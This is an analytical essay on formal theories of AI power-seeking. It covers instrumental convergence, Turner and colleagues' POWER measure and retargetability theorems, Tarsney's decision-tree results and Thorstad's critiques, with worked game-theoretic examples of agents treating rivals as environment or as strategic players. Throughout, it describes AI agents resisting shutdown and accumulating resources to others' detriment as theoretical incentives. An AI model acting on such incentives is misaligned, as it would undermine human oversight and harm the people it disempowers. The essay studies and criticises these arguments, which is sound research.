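# Power-seeking incentives when other agents are treated as environment or as strategic players

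## Power, goals and other agents: the basic definitions

Power-seeking, in the theory of rational agents, is behaviour that increases what an agent will be able to do later, such as saving money, staying alive, acquiring land or computers, or keeping a door unlocked. Philosophers and computer scientists study it because power seems useful for almost any purpose. Someone who knows nothing about a stranger's ambitions can still guess that the stranger would like an extra thousand pounds. If the same holds for artificial agents, people can predict some of their behaviour without knowing their goals. Some of that behaviour is unwelcome, because one agent's control over resources, or over its own off switch, may leave others worse off.

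The guess about the stranger assumes that nobody else acts differently once the money arrives, but often somebody does. For example, neighbours who see a man stockpiling rifles may buy rifles too, move away, or call the police. Whether a gain in power helps with most goals therefore depends on what one assumes about everybody else, and formal work on power-seeking uses several different assumptions.

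### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that persist unless designers explicitly counteract them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would resist being turned off, because it could not play chess while off. It would also gather space, time, matter and free energy, because almost every goal is easier to achieve with more of them.

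Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the idea as a thesis and named it instrumental convergence. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to it. The thesis is that achieving certain instrumental goals would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, acquiring resources, and improving cognition and technology. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, makes the stronger claim that gaining power and resources is the *best* way to pursue most objectives, not just a useful one.

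In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out a second gap: Bostrom's thesis conflates what would help an agent with what the agent would do. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Showing that power is useful does not show that agents will seek it, let alone at catastrophic cost to others.

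Both early authors considered rivals. Omohundro describes a case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, where an agent gains by making itself want revenge even when revenge would leave it worse off, and letting its opponents see the change. This works only because the opponents can respond. Bostrom's most dramatic claim, that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead to unlimited resource acquisition, concerns a "singleton", a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals. For agents that may have rivals, he writes that the convergent reasons are "complicated by strategic considerations in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

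### Markov decision processes and POWER

Most of the later theorems build on a model from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019). *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* uses a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a single agent acting in a series of steps. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy assigns an action to every state.

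A reward function R assigns a number to each state and represents the agent's goal. The discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, expresses how much the agent cares about the future. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. The value of a policy at state s is the expected sum of discounted rewards from s onwards. The optimal value, written V\*\_R(s, γ), is the highest value that any policy attains at s.

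An MDP has only one decision-maker. Any other people are modeled as part of the rule that turns states and actions into next states.

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. Optimal value measures how well an agent can do by one goal, so they average it over many, drawing R from a goal distribution D. After two corrections the measure, which they write in capitals, is

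POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R drawn from D of [V\*\_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent cannot control. The sum of future rewards grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because the agent counts more and more of the future. The factor (1 − γ)/γ corrects for this by turning the sum into a weighted average reward per step. It does so by dividing by the total of the discounts on all steps after the present, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ). For example, if every state gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, the optimal value is 10. Subtracting the present reward leaves 9, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 1, which is the reward at each step.

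For example, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. If the agent can never leave its current state, its future reward depends on a single draw, which averages 1/2, so that state's POWER is 1/2. If the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there, it will choose the state with the higher reward. The higher of two draws averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3.

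In general, the best of k draws averages k/(k+1). The chance that all k draws fall below some number x is x^k, so the chance that the best of them exceeds x is 1 − x^k. Averaging that chance over x from 0 to 1 gives 1 − 1/(k+1), which is k/(k+1). Three options give 3/4 and four give 4/5. The gain in POWER from each added option shrinks quickly, from 1/6 for the second to less than 0.01 for the eleventh.

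The number of reachable states does not fully determine POWER, however. Turner and colleagues also consider a state in which the agent can stay put or visit a neighbour that sends it straight back. The agent again has two rewards available, but it can collect the neighbour's only every other step. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1. This lies between the values for an agent that is stuck and one that can choose freely.

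One reason for some suspicion of the definition is that it depends on D, the distribution over goals. If D puts all its weight on the goal of sitting in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER of any state. The usual remedy is to choose a D that expresses ignorance about the agent's goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses finite decision trees rather than MDPs and requires that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leave a goal exactly as likely as before, and that the distribution rule out no region of possible goals. Independent uniform draws of each outcome's utility satisfy both conditions. Even so, Tarsney proves that no notion of power that counts as a convergent instrumental goal can rank every pair of options without substantive information about the agent's final goals.

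Thorstad's bank example also applies here. In an MDP, the reward function R must capture everything the agent cares about, including its scruples, so an agent that will not rob banks has an R that assigns lower reward to states in which it has robbed one. How often such an R occurs depends on the distribution D, and a D chosen to express ignorance gives no information about what designers will train into a system.

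The other questionable feature is the assumption of perfect play. For any given person, there is a policy that picks the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say that this person has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues offer a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows how to find. Their example uses a single environment with five final outcomes. With uniform rewards, a far-sighted agent scores 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it has yet to discover two of the routes, and 5/6 if it knows all the routes.

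### Two tests that can disagree

An action can favour power in two senses. It can lead to states with higher POWER on average, or it can be favoured for most goals, meaning that it is optimal for more than half of the goals under consideration.

In a simple fork, the two tests agree. Suppose the left branch leads to one final outcome, the right branch leads to two others, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. Going right leads to a state with POWER 2/3, compared with 1/2 for going left. Going right is also optimal for two thirds of goals, since each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the best.

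When the branches overlap, the action that leads to more POWER can be suboptimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER 2/3. The second action is optimal for two thirds of goals, and the first for only one third. The higher-POWER state can reach every long-run outcome that the other state can, plus one more. An agent that wants the extra outcome should go to the higher-POWER state, but for most goals that route is a detour.

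In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner gave a more informal version. A person can teleport to every place on earth except one, and could spend a moment upgrading the device to reach that place too. The upgrade would increase the person's power, but most people would skip it because they want to go somewhere else.

The two tests disagree because POWER averages values and the other test counts goals. With three equally likely goals, suppose one action has values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0, and another has values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The first action is better for two of the three goals, but its average value is 0.4, compared with about 0.63 for the second. The power-seeking theorems include results of both kinds, so anyone who reads that an agent "tends to seek power" should check which test the author means.

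### Games

Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents, but wrote that they did not yet understand formally if, when or why POWER-seeking disempowers others. Game theory is a more natural tool for studying this question than an MDP.

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan of action. In a game that unfolds over time, it corresponds to a policy in an MDP.

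Two invented villages, Upstream and Downstream, lie on a river. Upstream can build a dam, which gives it control of the water, or leave the river open. Downstream can trade with Upstream or close the road between them. In each cell below, Upstream's payoff comes first.

| | Downstream trades | Downstream closes the road |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream builds the dam | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Upstream leaves the river open | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |

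A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player, so this game has four, one per cell. A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible given the other players' strategies. If Upstream dams the river, Downstream's best response is to close the road, which gives it a payoff of 1 rather than 0. If Upstream leaves the river open, Downstream's best response is to trade. Upstream's best response is to dam the river in both cases.

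An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies. In this game, the only equilibrium is for Upstream to build the dam and Downstream to close the road, which gives each village a payoff of 1. Both would prefer an open river and trade, which gives each a payoff of 3, but that profile is not an equilibrium because Upstream does better by building the dam if Downstream trades.

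So far each village knows what the other wants. In a Bayesian game, each player has private information, called its type. Here a type is usually a goal. Suppose that Downstream may be wary, with the payoffs in the table, or may be run by merchants who want only a busy road and will trade whatever happens. Upstream cannot tell which, and assigns probability q to the merchants. In equilibrium Upstream still builds, the wary type closes the road and the merchants trade, so Upstream's expected payoff is 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q. A probability distribution over another player's goals resembles the goal distribution in POWER, and later researchers have extended POWER to Bayesian games.

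### Four ways to model another agent

Calculating the dam's value to Upstream requires an assumption about how Downstream behaves. The simplest is that Downstream follows a fixed policy. If the wary Downstream always trades, Upstream gets 4 with the dam and 3 with the open river. If it always closes the road, Upstream gets 1 with the dam and 0 with the open river. The dam adds 1 in each case, and Upstream faces an ordinary MDP in which Downstream's behavior is part of the environment, like rainfall.

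A more cautious modeller treats Downstream as an arbitrary opponent, who may do anything, including things that hurt Downstream, and considers only the worst case. Upstream is then guaranteed 1 if it builds and 0 if it does not.

One can instead model Downstream as a player that pursues its own goal and chooses at the same time as Upstream. In equilibrium, Upstream builds the dam, Downstream closes the road, and Upstream gets 1. This equals the worst-case figure only because Downstream's best response to a dam is also the response that hurts Upstream most, which is not true in many games. Many games also have several equilibria with different payoffs, and in those games assuming equilibrium does not by itself determine what a gain in power is worth.

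Finally, Downstream may be a player who responds to what it sees, and a dam is hard to hide. If Downstream looks at the river before deciding about the road, building leads it to close the road, which gives Upstream a payoff of 1. Leaving the river open leads to trade and a payoff of 3. The payoffs in the table have not changed, and the dam still adds 1 if Downstream's choice is held fixed, but building now lowers Upstream's payoff by 2 because Downstream's choice depends on it. If Upstream may instead be facing the merchants, with probability q, building has an expected payoff of 1 + 3q, compared with a certain 3 for not building. Upstream should therefore build only if it thinks q is above two thirds.

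## Folding other agents into the environment

To apply the power-seeking theorems to a world with other people in it, a modeller must represent those people within an MDP. The usual way is to assume that each person follows a known policy and to include that policy in the transition probabilities.

Suppose the world is in state s, the agent takes action a, and another agent takes action b at the same time. Write T(s′|s, a, b) for the probability that the next state is s′, and π(b|s) for the probability that the other agent takes action b in state s. The folded transition probability is

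T\_π(s′|s, a) = Σ\_b π(b|s) × T(s′|s, a, b).

The sum weights each of the other agent's possible actions by its probability. Suppose Downstream leaves the road open on 70% of days while the river is open. Carts that Upstream sends arrive 90% of the time when the road is open and never when it is closed. The folded probability that a cart arrives is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.63. If Downstream opens the road on only 10% of days once the river is dammed, the probability falls to 0.09.

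An optimal policy in the folded MDP is a best response to π. Computing POWER this way therefore assumes that the agent knows the other agents' policies exactly and plays optimally against them.

In the video game Pac-Man, a player moves through a maze while ghosts give chase. Turner and colleagues treat the ghosts' movements as part of the environment's dynamics. They discard the game's score and ask what a player with some other goal would do. If going left means immediate death, going right tends to be better, because left leads to a single "game over" state while other directions lead to thousands of long-run outcomes.

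### The relabelling argument

The proof behind such claims describes each option by how often it takes the agent to each state, with later visits discounted. An option's value is the sum, over all states, of the discounted number of visits times the reward there. One set of options contains a copy of a smaller set if swapping some pairs of states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one.

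Suppose the options after going right contain a copy of the options after going left. Write Left(R) and Right(R) for the best values that the agent can get from each branch under goal R, and φR for the goal that results from swapping the rewards of the paired states. If R favours left, then

Left(φR) ≤ Right(R) < Left(R) ≤ Right(φR).

The middle inequality is the assumption that R favours left. The outer two hold because swapping the rewards along with the states leaves an option's value unchanged, and the swapped version of every left-hand option is available on the right. Therefore φR favours right. Different goals have different counterparts, so at least as many goals favour right as favour left.

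Turner and colleagues do this counting within an "orbit", the set of all goals made by shuffling which state gets which reward. The branches must also be separate, so that the agent can reach each region only through the action that leads there. This version holds at every discount rate, but exact copies are rare. For agents that care only about their long-run average reward, Turner and colleagues prove a version that compares only the places where the agent can end up. It follows that such agents tend not to end up in any one inescapable state, including one that represents shutdown.

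In a simple example, an agent reaches a fork in a corridor, with two rooms on the left (L1 and L2) and three on the right (R1, R2 and R3). The agent stays permanently in whichever room it enters and cares only about which room that is. The right side contains a copy of the left, since L1 can be swapped with R1 and L2 with R2, leaving R3 unchanged. There are 120 ways to assign five different rewards to the five rooms. The best room is on the left in 48 of them, and the swap turns each of these into an assignment where R1 or R2 is best. R3 is best in the remaining 24. Going right is therefore optimal for 72 of the 120 goals, or 3/5.

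If a rival always closes R2 and R3, folding in this policy leaves three rooms within reach. Right is then optimal only if R1 is the best of them, which is true for 1/3 of goals. With uniform rewards, the POWER of the right-hand branch drops from 3/4 to 1/2, while that of the left stays at 2/3. The theorem still holds, but it now implies that left is optimal for most goals, because the left branch of the folded graph contains a copy of the right. Predicting which branch is optimal for most goals therefore requires knowing the rival's policy as well as the building's floor plan.

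A less predictable rival causes a different problem. Suppose that after the agent has gone right, the rival tosses a coin and closes R2 and R3 on heads. The agent can still be sure of getting R1, but it can get R2 or R3 only half the time. Right now has only one certain outcome, so it no longer contains a copy of left, which has two. Left doesn't contain a copy of right either, because none of its outcomes depend on chance, so the theorem doesn't apply in either direction. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in the dynamics can make their similarity condition hard to satisfy.

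Direct calculation does not settle this case either, because the result depends on how the goals are distributed. With independent uniform rewards, right is optimal for 13/30 of goals, or about 43%. If each goal instead rewards only one of the five rooms, right is optimal for 3/5 of goals. These are the goals whose rewarded room is on the right, where going right gives a 1/2 chance of reaching it and going left gives none.

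### Rivals who react

The door-closer so far doesn't react to anything, but folding also works for a rival that reacts to the current state, because π(b|s) depends on s. Downstream has a policy of this kind if it looks at the river before deciding about the road. It would be a mistake to observe that Downstream always trades while the river is open, fold in "always trade", and then use the model to decide whether to build.

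Rivals with memory are harder to fold into the environment. Suppose the rival closes R2 and R3 only if the agent stole his spare key yesterday. "Standing at the fork" no longer describes the state adequately, because it omits whether the agent stole the key. The modeller can fix this by splitting the state in two, one for each case. Right is then optimal for 1/3 of goals if the agent took the key and for 3/5 if it did not.

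This repair can require many more states. If the rival remembers everything, the model needs a separate state for every possible history, but the theorems of Turner and colleagues assume a finite number of states. If the rival learns, the states must record what he has learned, which is a reason for experimenters to freeze one player's policy while the other learns. The enlarged model also contains two versions of room R1, one with an aggrieved rival outside and one without. If the two versions' rewards are drawn independently, many of the resulting goals involve caring about the rival's mood for its own sake, and the duplicate rooms inflate the count of options. If both versions must have the same reward, some swaps of rewards are no longer permitted, and any argument that relies on those swaps fails.

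These fixes don't work for a rival who reacts to the agent's goal. The following argument is an inference from the proof, not a theorem of Turner and colleagues.

The right-hand branch now has a fourth room, and the rival closes one room on that side. If he always closes the same room, three remain, and going right is optimal for 3/5 of goals, whichever room he has picked. If he instead knows what the agent wants and closes the right-hand room it likes best, going right is optimal only when the two best of the six rooms are both on the right, which has probability 4/6 × 3/5, or 2/5. With uniform rewards, the average value of going right also falls from 3/4 to 3/5, below the 2/3 available on the left. Although the rival still closes only one room, going left is now optimal for most goals and has the higher average value.

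The proof fails at its last inequality. Suppose L1 is worth 6 to the agent, R1 is worth 5, R2, R3 and R4 are worth 4, 3 and 2, and L2 is worth 1. The rival closes R1, and the agent goes left for 6. Swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 should produce a goal that favours right, since R1 is now worth 6. But the rival closes R1 again, leaving the best room on the right worth 3, and the agent goes left for L1, which is worth 5. Turner and colleagues permute the rewards while keeping the sets of options fixed, but here the options change with the rewards. The theorem holds for the graph made by folding in the rival's response to any particular goal, but agents with most of the other goals in the orbit would never face that graph.

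The argument would work if the rival's response to each swapped goal always left the relabelled copy open. Obliging rivals meet this condition. For example, a rival that closes the right-hand room the agent likes *least* never blocks the room the agent wants most, so right is optimal for 2/3 of goals.

Suppose a rival reads the agent's plan but has no other clue to its goal. The plan is a list of doors to try in order, and the rival locks the first right-hand door on the list. The folding formula fails because whether R1 is locked depends on the whole plan and not on the state, so no single set of transition probabilities describes the rival. The relabelling argument can still hold. An agent that wants R1 can list R2 first and R1 below it, so every right-hand room is still attainable, and right is optimal for 2/3 of goals. The results of whole plans form a finite set that does not change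 with the goal, and the key lemmas apply to any such set. The modeller just has to list the results plan by plan instead of reading them off a graph. Once the rival learns to recognise decoys, he is reading the goal, and the argument fails as before.

### Retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the relabelling argument needs neither an MDP nor an optimal agent. The argument applies to any procedure that takes parameters and produces a choice, such as a planning algorithm with a utility function or a training run with a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if a single permutation turns every parameter setting that favours A into one that favours B. In every orbit, at least as many settings then favour B as favour A. If n permutations do this and no two of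 them ever produce the same setting, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

Their example is a simplified Pac-Man game with three outcomes, which are dying to a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them, and swapping its utility with the cherry's or the apple's turns each of those into two assignments that favour survival. The decision procedure need not maximise anything. A procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death on a 1 and survival otherwise is retargetable towards survival, but one that chooses death whatever its parameters is not.

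Turner and Tadepalli discuss the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose a training algorithm explores well enough to find a sword a few rooms away. The trained agent stays in the first room if the key there carries more reward than the sword, and leaves if the two rewards are swapped. DQN, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, never leaves the first room under any such reward, so changing these rewards can't retarget it to leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world.

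Since the theorem's statement does not include transition probabilities, a modeller may treat a rival that can read the agent's goal as part of the procedure. The theorem then applies only if the agent and the rival together are retargetable, and in the six-room example they are not. A retargetable procedure would go right for at least half of each orbit, but the combined procedure does so for only 2/5 whenever the six rewards differ. Turner and Tadepalli list non-retargetable procedures among the cases their results do not cover. They meant features of the AI's own decision-making, but a well-informed opponent can have the same effect.

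### Decision trees and the pizza order

Tarsney wanted a more general result that did not depend on discounted rewards. His finite decision trees contain choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch, and chance nodes, where each branch has a probability fixed in advance. Other agents can enter only as chance events. A tree handles memory better than an MDP because each node has its own past, so a rival can behave differently at two nodes that differ only in their history. But the tree stays the same while the agent's utilities vary, so it cannot represent a rival who reacts to the agent's goal.

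A strategy in such a tree produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each final outcome. Tarsney gives four definitions of power, each comparing the sets of lotteries that two branches make available. He then asks how often a "random agent" would pick the more powerful branch. A random agent is an expected-utility maximiser whose goal is drawn from any distribution that satisfies his ignorance conditions, excluding total indifference.

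| Power relation | What makes one branch more powerful | How often a random agent picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery that the other branch offers, and more | More than half the time |
| Interiority | The other branch's lotteries all lie strictly inside its own set | Always |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | At least half the time |
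| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | More than half the time |

Adding options does not always attract more agents, which is why permuted inclusion guarantees only that at least half will choose the more powerful option. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between a lottery with the first two probabilities swapped and another that makes outcome 2 even more likely. Down is more powerful, but an agent goes down only if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, which half of agents do. The additional lottery does not raise that share because it appeals only to agents that would go down anyway.

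Tarsney argues that survival usually counts as power in the sense of inclusion, because a living agent could get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing. He admits that this takes "a modicum of idealization". It may take more when other agents are present, because they may respond to whether the agent is alive. For example, neighbours may guard against a man who owns forty rifles even while he does nothing, and stop once he is dead. Surviving and doing nothing then leads to a different lottery from dying.

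All four relations leave many pairs of branches unranked. Tarsney proves that such gaps are unavoidable with an example like this one, which has three possible outcomes. The first branch lets the agent eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should eliminate it, for an expected utility of 1 instead of 4/5. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent between the others should raise that outcome's probability, for an expected utility of 3/5 instead of 1/2. Most agents would choose the first branch if goals are distributed close to the first extreme, and the second if they are distributed close to the other. Both kinds of distribution satisfy the ignorance conditions, so no complete ranking can be right for both.

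The coin-tossing rival at the fork creates such a pair. Neither branch contains a relabelled copy of the other, and the figure for going right varies between 43% and 60% as the goals change. A rival can therefore make it impossible to rank two branches by power, even when they were easy to rank without him.

Tarsney addresses other agents directly in his closing remarks, where he imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all happen to like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if anyone suggested other toppings, the rest would go along. Each friend therefore has absolute power, meaning that they could bring about any outcome with certainty.

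Folding produces the same conclusion. Folding the others' deference into Ann's MDP puts every pizza on the menu within her reach, and doing the same for Ben puts every pizza within his. With ten pizzas and independent uniform tastes, each has a POWER of 10/11, or about 0.91. Both calculations are correct, but each is based on the other person never insisting. If Ann and Ben both insist and toss a coin to decide, each gets their own favourite half the time and the other's favourite half the time, for an average value of about 0.70. Adding up everyone's POWER would therefore give a total that people with conflicting tastes could not exercise together.

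Tarsney concludes that when agents want different things and will not defer, power must be at least partly rivalrous, because one person can be sure of getting an outcome only if others cannot prevent it. He leaves open when disempowering others is itself useful for most goals, and he expects his results to be less informative about agents in a world of many powers than about an agent with a chance at absolute power.

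### Thorstad's criticism

The difficulties so far concern the agent's options, but Thorstad objects mainly to the treatment of goals. He argues that the case for AI catastrophe depends on a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which he does not think the theorems establish. The claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

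One problem is that the theorems of Turner and colleagues show only that many goals favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. For example, in the folded model, the 63% of carts that arrive do so because Downstream opens the road, and without Downstream there is nobody to trade with at the other end.

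Thorstad also doubts that the threat would last. He proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything else the agent could do, so by the theorem most goals favour going there. A defender of the theorems can accept this, but then there is an easy way to make AI systems safe. Alternatively, they can reply that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for that reply, but it abandons the counting of states that the argument against shutdown relied on. The dilemma arises because the count depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world, as it did with the two versions of R1.

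Thorstad's last objection is that swapped goals do not affect what an agent does. Suppose an agent values being shut down at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. It will shut itself down, even though most rearrangements of those numbers would favour staying on. The rearrangements would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, but he sees no reason to assume so. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he does not think it was luck that these values are not reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her increases the number of bad rearrangements without making him any more dangerous.

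This objection seems right about what counting goals can establish by itself. Turner and colleagues concede part of it, noting that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that finding one without bad incentives may be hard. Whether it is hard depends on how training shapes goals, which the theorems do not model.

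In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) had earlier raised a similar objection, which he called "designer neutrality", along with four others. Tarsney answered that version in part. He agreed that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory general proof that power is useful for most goals, and offered his decision-tree results to help fill the gap. He also accepted that real AI systems might predictably have goals that disincline them to seek power, but he thought a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". That is a fair point about how much certainty the worry requires, but it does not answer Thorstad's objection, because the 50/50 figure itself comes from treating the agent's goals as random.

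## Power measured against fixed strategies of the other players

Adding different players' POWER makes sense only if the values are all based on the same description of how everyone behaves. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Jacob Stavrianos and Turner, posting as midco and TurnTrout, 2021) uses a strategy profile, which specifies a strategy for every player, and measures each player's POWER against the other players' strategies in that profile.

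The motivating example is a team project. Each member has a goal, such as finishing quickly or including a favourite feature. A member can get the best possible result if their colleagues follow every order, and gets the worst if they sabotage everything. Most colleagues do neither, because they have their own goals.

### The definition for Bayesian games

In the Bayesian games that Stavrianos and Turner consider, each player first receives a type, drawn from a joint distribution that everyone knows. The players then choose their actions independently, without seeing what the others do. Player i's reward, r\_i(t\_i, a), depends on i's type t\_i and on the list a of everyone's actions. A strategy assigns each type an action or a probability distribution over actions.

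Write σ for the strategy profile and σ\_−i for the strategies of everyone except i. Let f\_i(t\_i, a\_i, σ\_−i) be the reward that player i can expect from action a\_i, averaged over the other players' possible types (given i's own) and over any randomness in their choices. Then

POWER(i, σ) = average over t\_i of [the maximum over a\_i of f\_i(t\_i, a\_i, σ\_−i)].

There is no discount rate because the game has only one step. Player i's own strategy doesn't appear on the right-hand side either, so if Downstream trades, Upstream's POWER is 4 even if Upstream leaves the river open and collects only 3.

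Because the definition allows types to be correlated, it can handle the door-closer who knows which right-hand room the agent likes best, a rival that folding could not handle. He learns the agent's goal from his type, and his strategy is to close the agent's favourite right-hand room. With six rooms and uniform rewards, the agent gets its favourite room if that room is on the left (probability 1/3) and its second favourite otherwise. Its POWER is therefore 1/3 × 6/7 + 2/3 × 5/7, or about 0.76, compared with 5/6, or about 0.83, against a rival who always closes the same room.

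Turner explained in a comment under the post that he at first thought power might be the ability to "enforce your will even against the best efforts of the other players". That would mean assuming that everyone else minimises the agent's reward, whatever its goal. He decided that this "wasn't quite right". In an MDP, POWER describes the agent's situation, which is the current state. In a one-shot game, he reasoned, the corresponding situation is what the other players are doing. A worst-case measure ignores what they are doing, so a team member with helpful colleagues would have no more power than one with saboteurs, as long as the helpful colleagues were *able* to do the same damage. Such a measure gives the agent's guaranteed value, which is different from its power given what the other players are doing.

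*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) varies one player's preferences while holding the other players' preferences, rather than their strategies, constant. The others can therefore act differently as that player's preferences change. In POWER, each of the other players' behaviour can vary only with their own type.

### The constant-sum theorem

A game is constant-sum if the players' rewards add up to the same number c in every outcome, and zero-sum if c is zero. Stavrianos and Turner prove that in a constant-sum game the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and that the sum equals c exactly when the strategy profile σ is an equilibrium.

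The proof compares what each player could get with what they do get. Player i's best action does at least as well as the actions that σ\_i actually chooses. Summing over players,

Σ\_i POWER(i, σ) ≥ Σ\_i (i's expected reward under σ) = expected value of Σ\_i r\_i(t\_i, a) = c.

The two sides of the inequality are equal for player i only if σ\_i is already a best response to σ\_−i. The totals are therefore equal only if every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

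In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher gets 1 if the coins match and −1 if they differ, and the mismatcher gets the reverse. Suppose both always show heads. The matcher gets 1 by continuing to show heads, and the mismatcher could get 1 by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1. Their POWER adds up to 2 because each player's POWER is measured with the other's strategy held fixed. The players could not both get 1 in the same round, since their rewards always add up to 0.

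More generally, suppose the matcher shows heads with probability p and the mismatcher with probability q. The matcher expects 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, so its POWER is |2q − 1|. Likewise, the mismatcher's POWER is |2p − 1|. Both are zero only when p and q are both 1/2, the game's only equilibrium.

Turner had expected the total to be constant in every profile, and at first did not believe the theorem when Stavrianos proposed it.

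The average over goals covers much less variation here than it does for a single agent. Suppose player 1 could have either of two goals while everyone else's types stay the same. The rewards must add up to c in both cases, so the two goals must give player 1 identical rewards. Goals can differ only if several players' goals change together, as when a coin toss decides who is the matcher. In a two-player game, each player can then work out the other's goal from their own. The theorem therefore describes opponents who know that they want exactly opposite things, rather than strangers with goals drawn at random.

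### Power scarcity

Stavrianos and Turner take the theorem to suggest a general principle of power scarcity, under which one player's gain in POWER tends to mean another's loss. In a chess game between two beginners, each could win by playing perfectly against the other's mistakes. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, with draws counted as wins for Black, the beginners' POWER adds up to 2. For two perfect players, it adds up to 0. Stavrianos and Turner conclude that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. This fits Turner's earlier conjecture that agents don't fight over resources until they are sufficiently advanced.

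Stavrianos later described the mechanism more precisely in a comment, writing that improving your play has no effect on your own POWER but lowers your opponents'. This is right if "improving" means becoming harder to exploit, but not if it means winning more. Suppose the matcher always shows heads and the mismatcher tosses a fair coin, so that total POWER is 1. If the mismatcher notices the pattern and switches to always showing tails, it wins every round but becomes predictable, so the matcher's POWER rises from 0 to 1 and the total rises to 2. In a two-player constant-sum game with known goals, the opponent's POWER is the constant total payoff c minus the least a player's own strategy could earn, so the player can lower it only by raising that minimum.

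The theorem also gives a lower bound on total POWER, which is weaker than showing that one player can gain POWER only if another loses some. For example, if both players of matching pennies toss fair coins and the matcher starts to favour heads, the mismatcher gains POWER and the matcher loses none.

At equilibrium the total is constant, but in a two-player game nothing can shift from one player to the other. In a two-player constant-sum game, each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium and equals their guaranteed value (*The Benefits of Coarse Preferences*, 2022). Scarcity appears when we compare two games with the same total. Under perfect play, a chess player who starts with an extra queen gains exactly as much as the opponent loses. Scarcity also appears with three players. If a judge with nothing at stake awards a prize of 1 to either Ann or Ben, both awards are equilibria,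 and changing the judge's choice moves a POWER of 1 from one to the other.

One reader asked whether scarcity holds outside constant-sum games. Stavrianos replied that he and Turner conjectured that it does, but had proved only limiting cases. The inequality in the proof suggests a reason for doubt. In any game, total POWER equals total expected reward plus whatever the players are forgoing by not playing best responses. In a constant-sum game the first part never changes. In the dam game it does:

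| Profile | Upstream's POWER | Downstream's POWER | Total POWER | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River open, Downstream trades | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Dam built, Downstream trades | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| River open, road closed | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Dam built, road closed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

When the river is open and the villages trade, building the dam reduces Downstream's POWER by 2 units without increasing Upstream's. Closing the road then reduces Upstream's POWER by 3 units without increasing Downstream's. POWER does become scarce as the players reach equilibrium, but both villages end up with less because these actions destroy POWER rather than transfer it.

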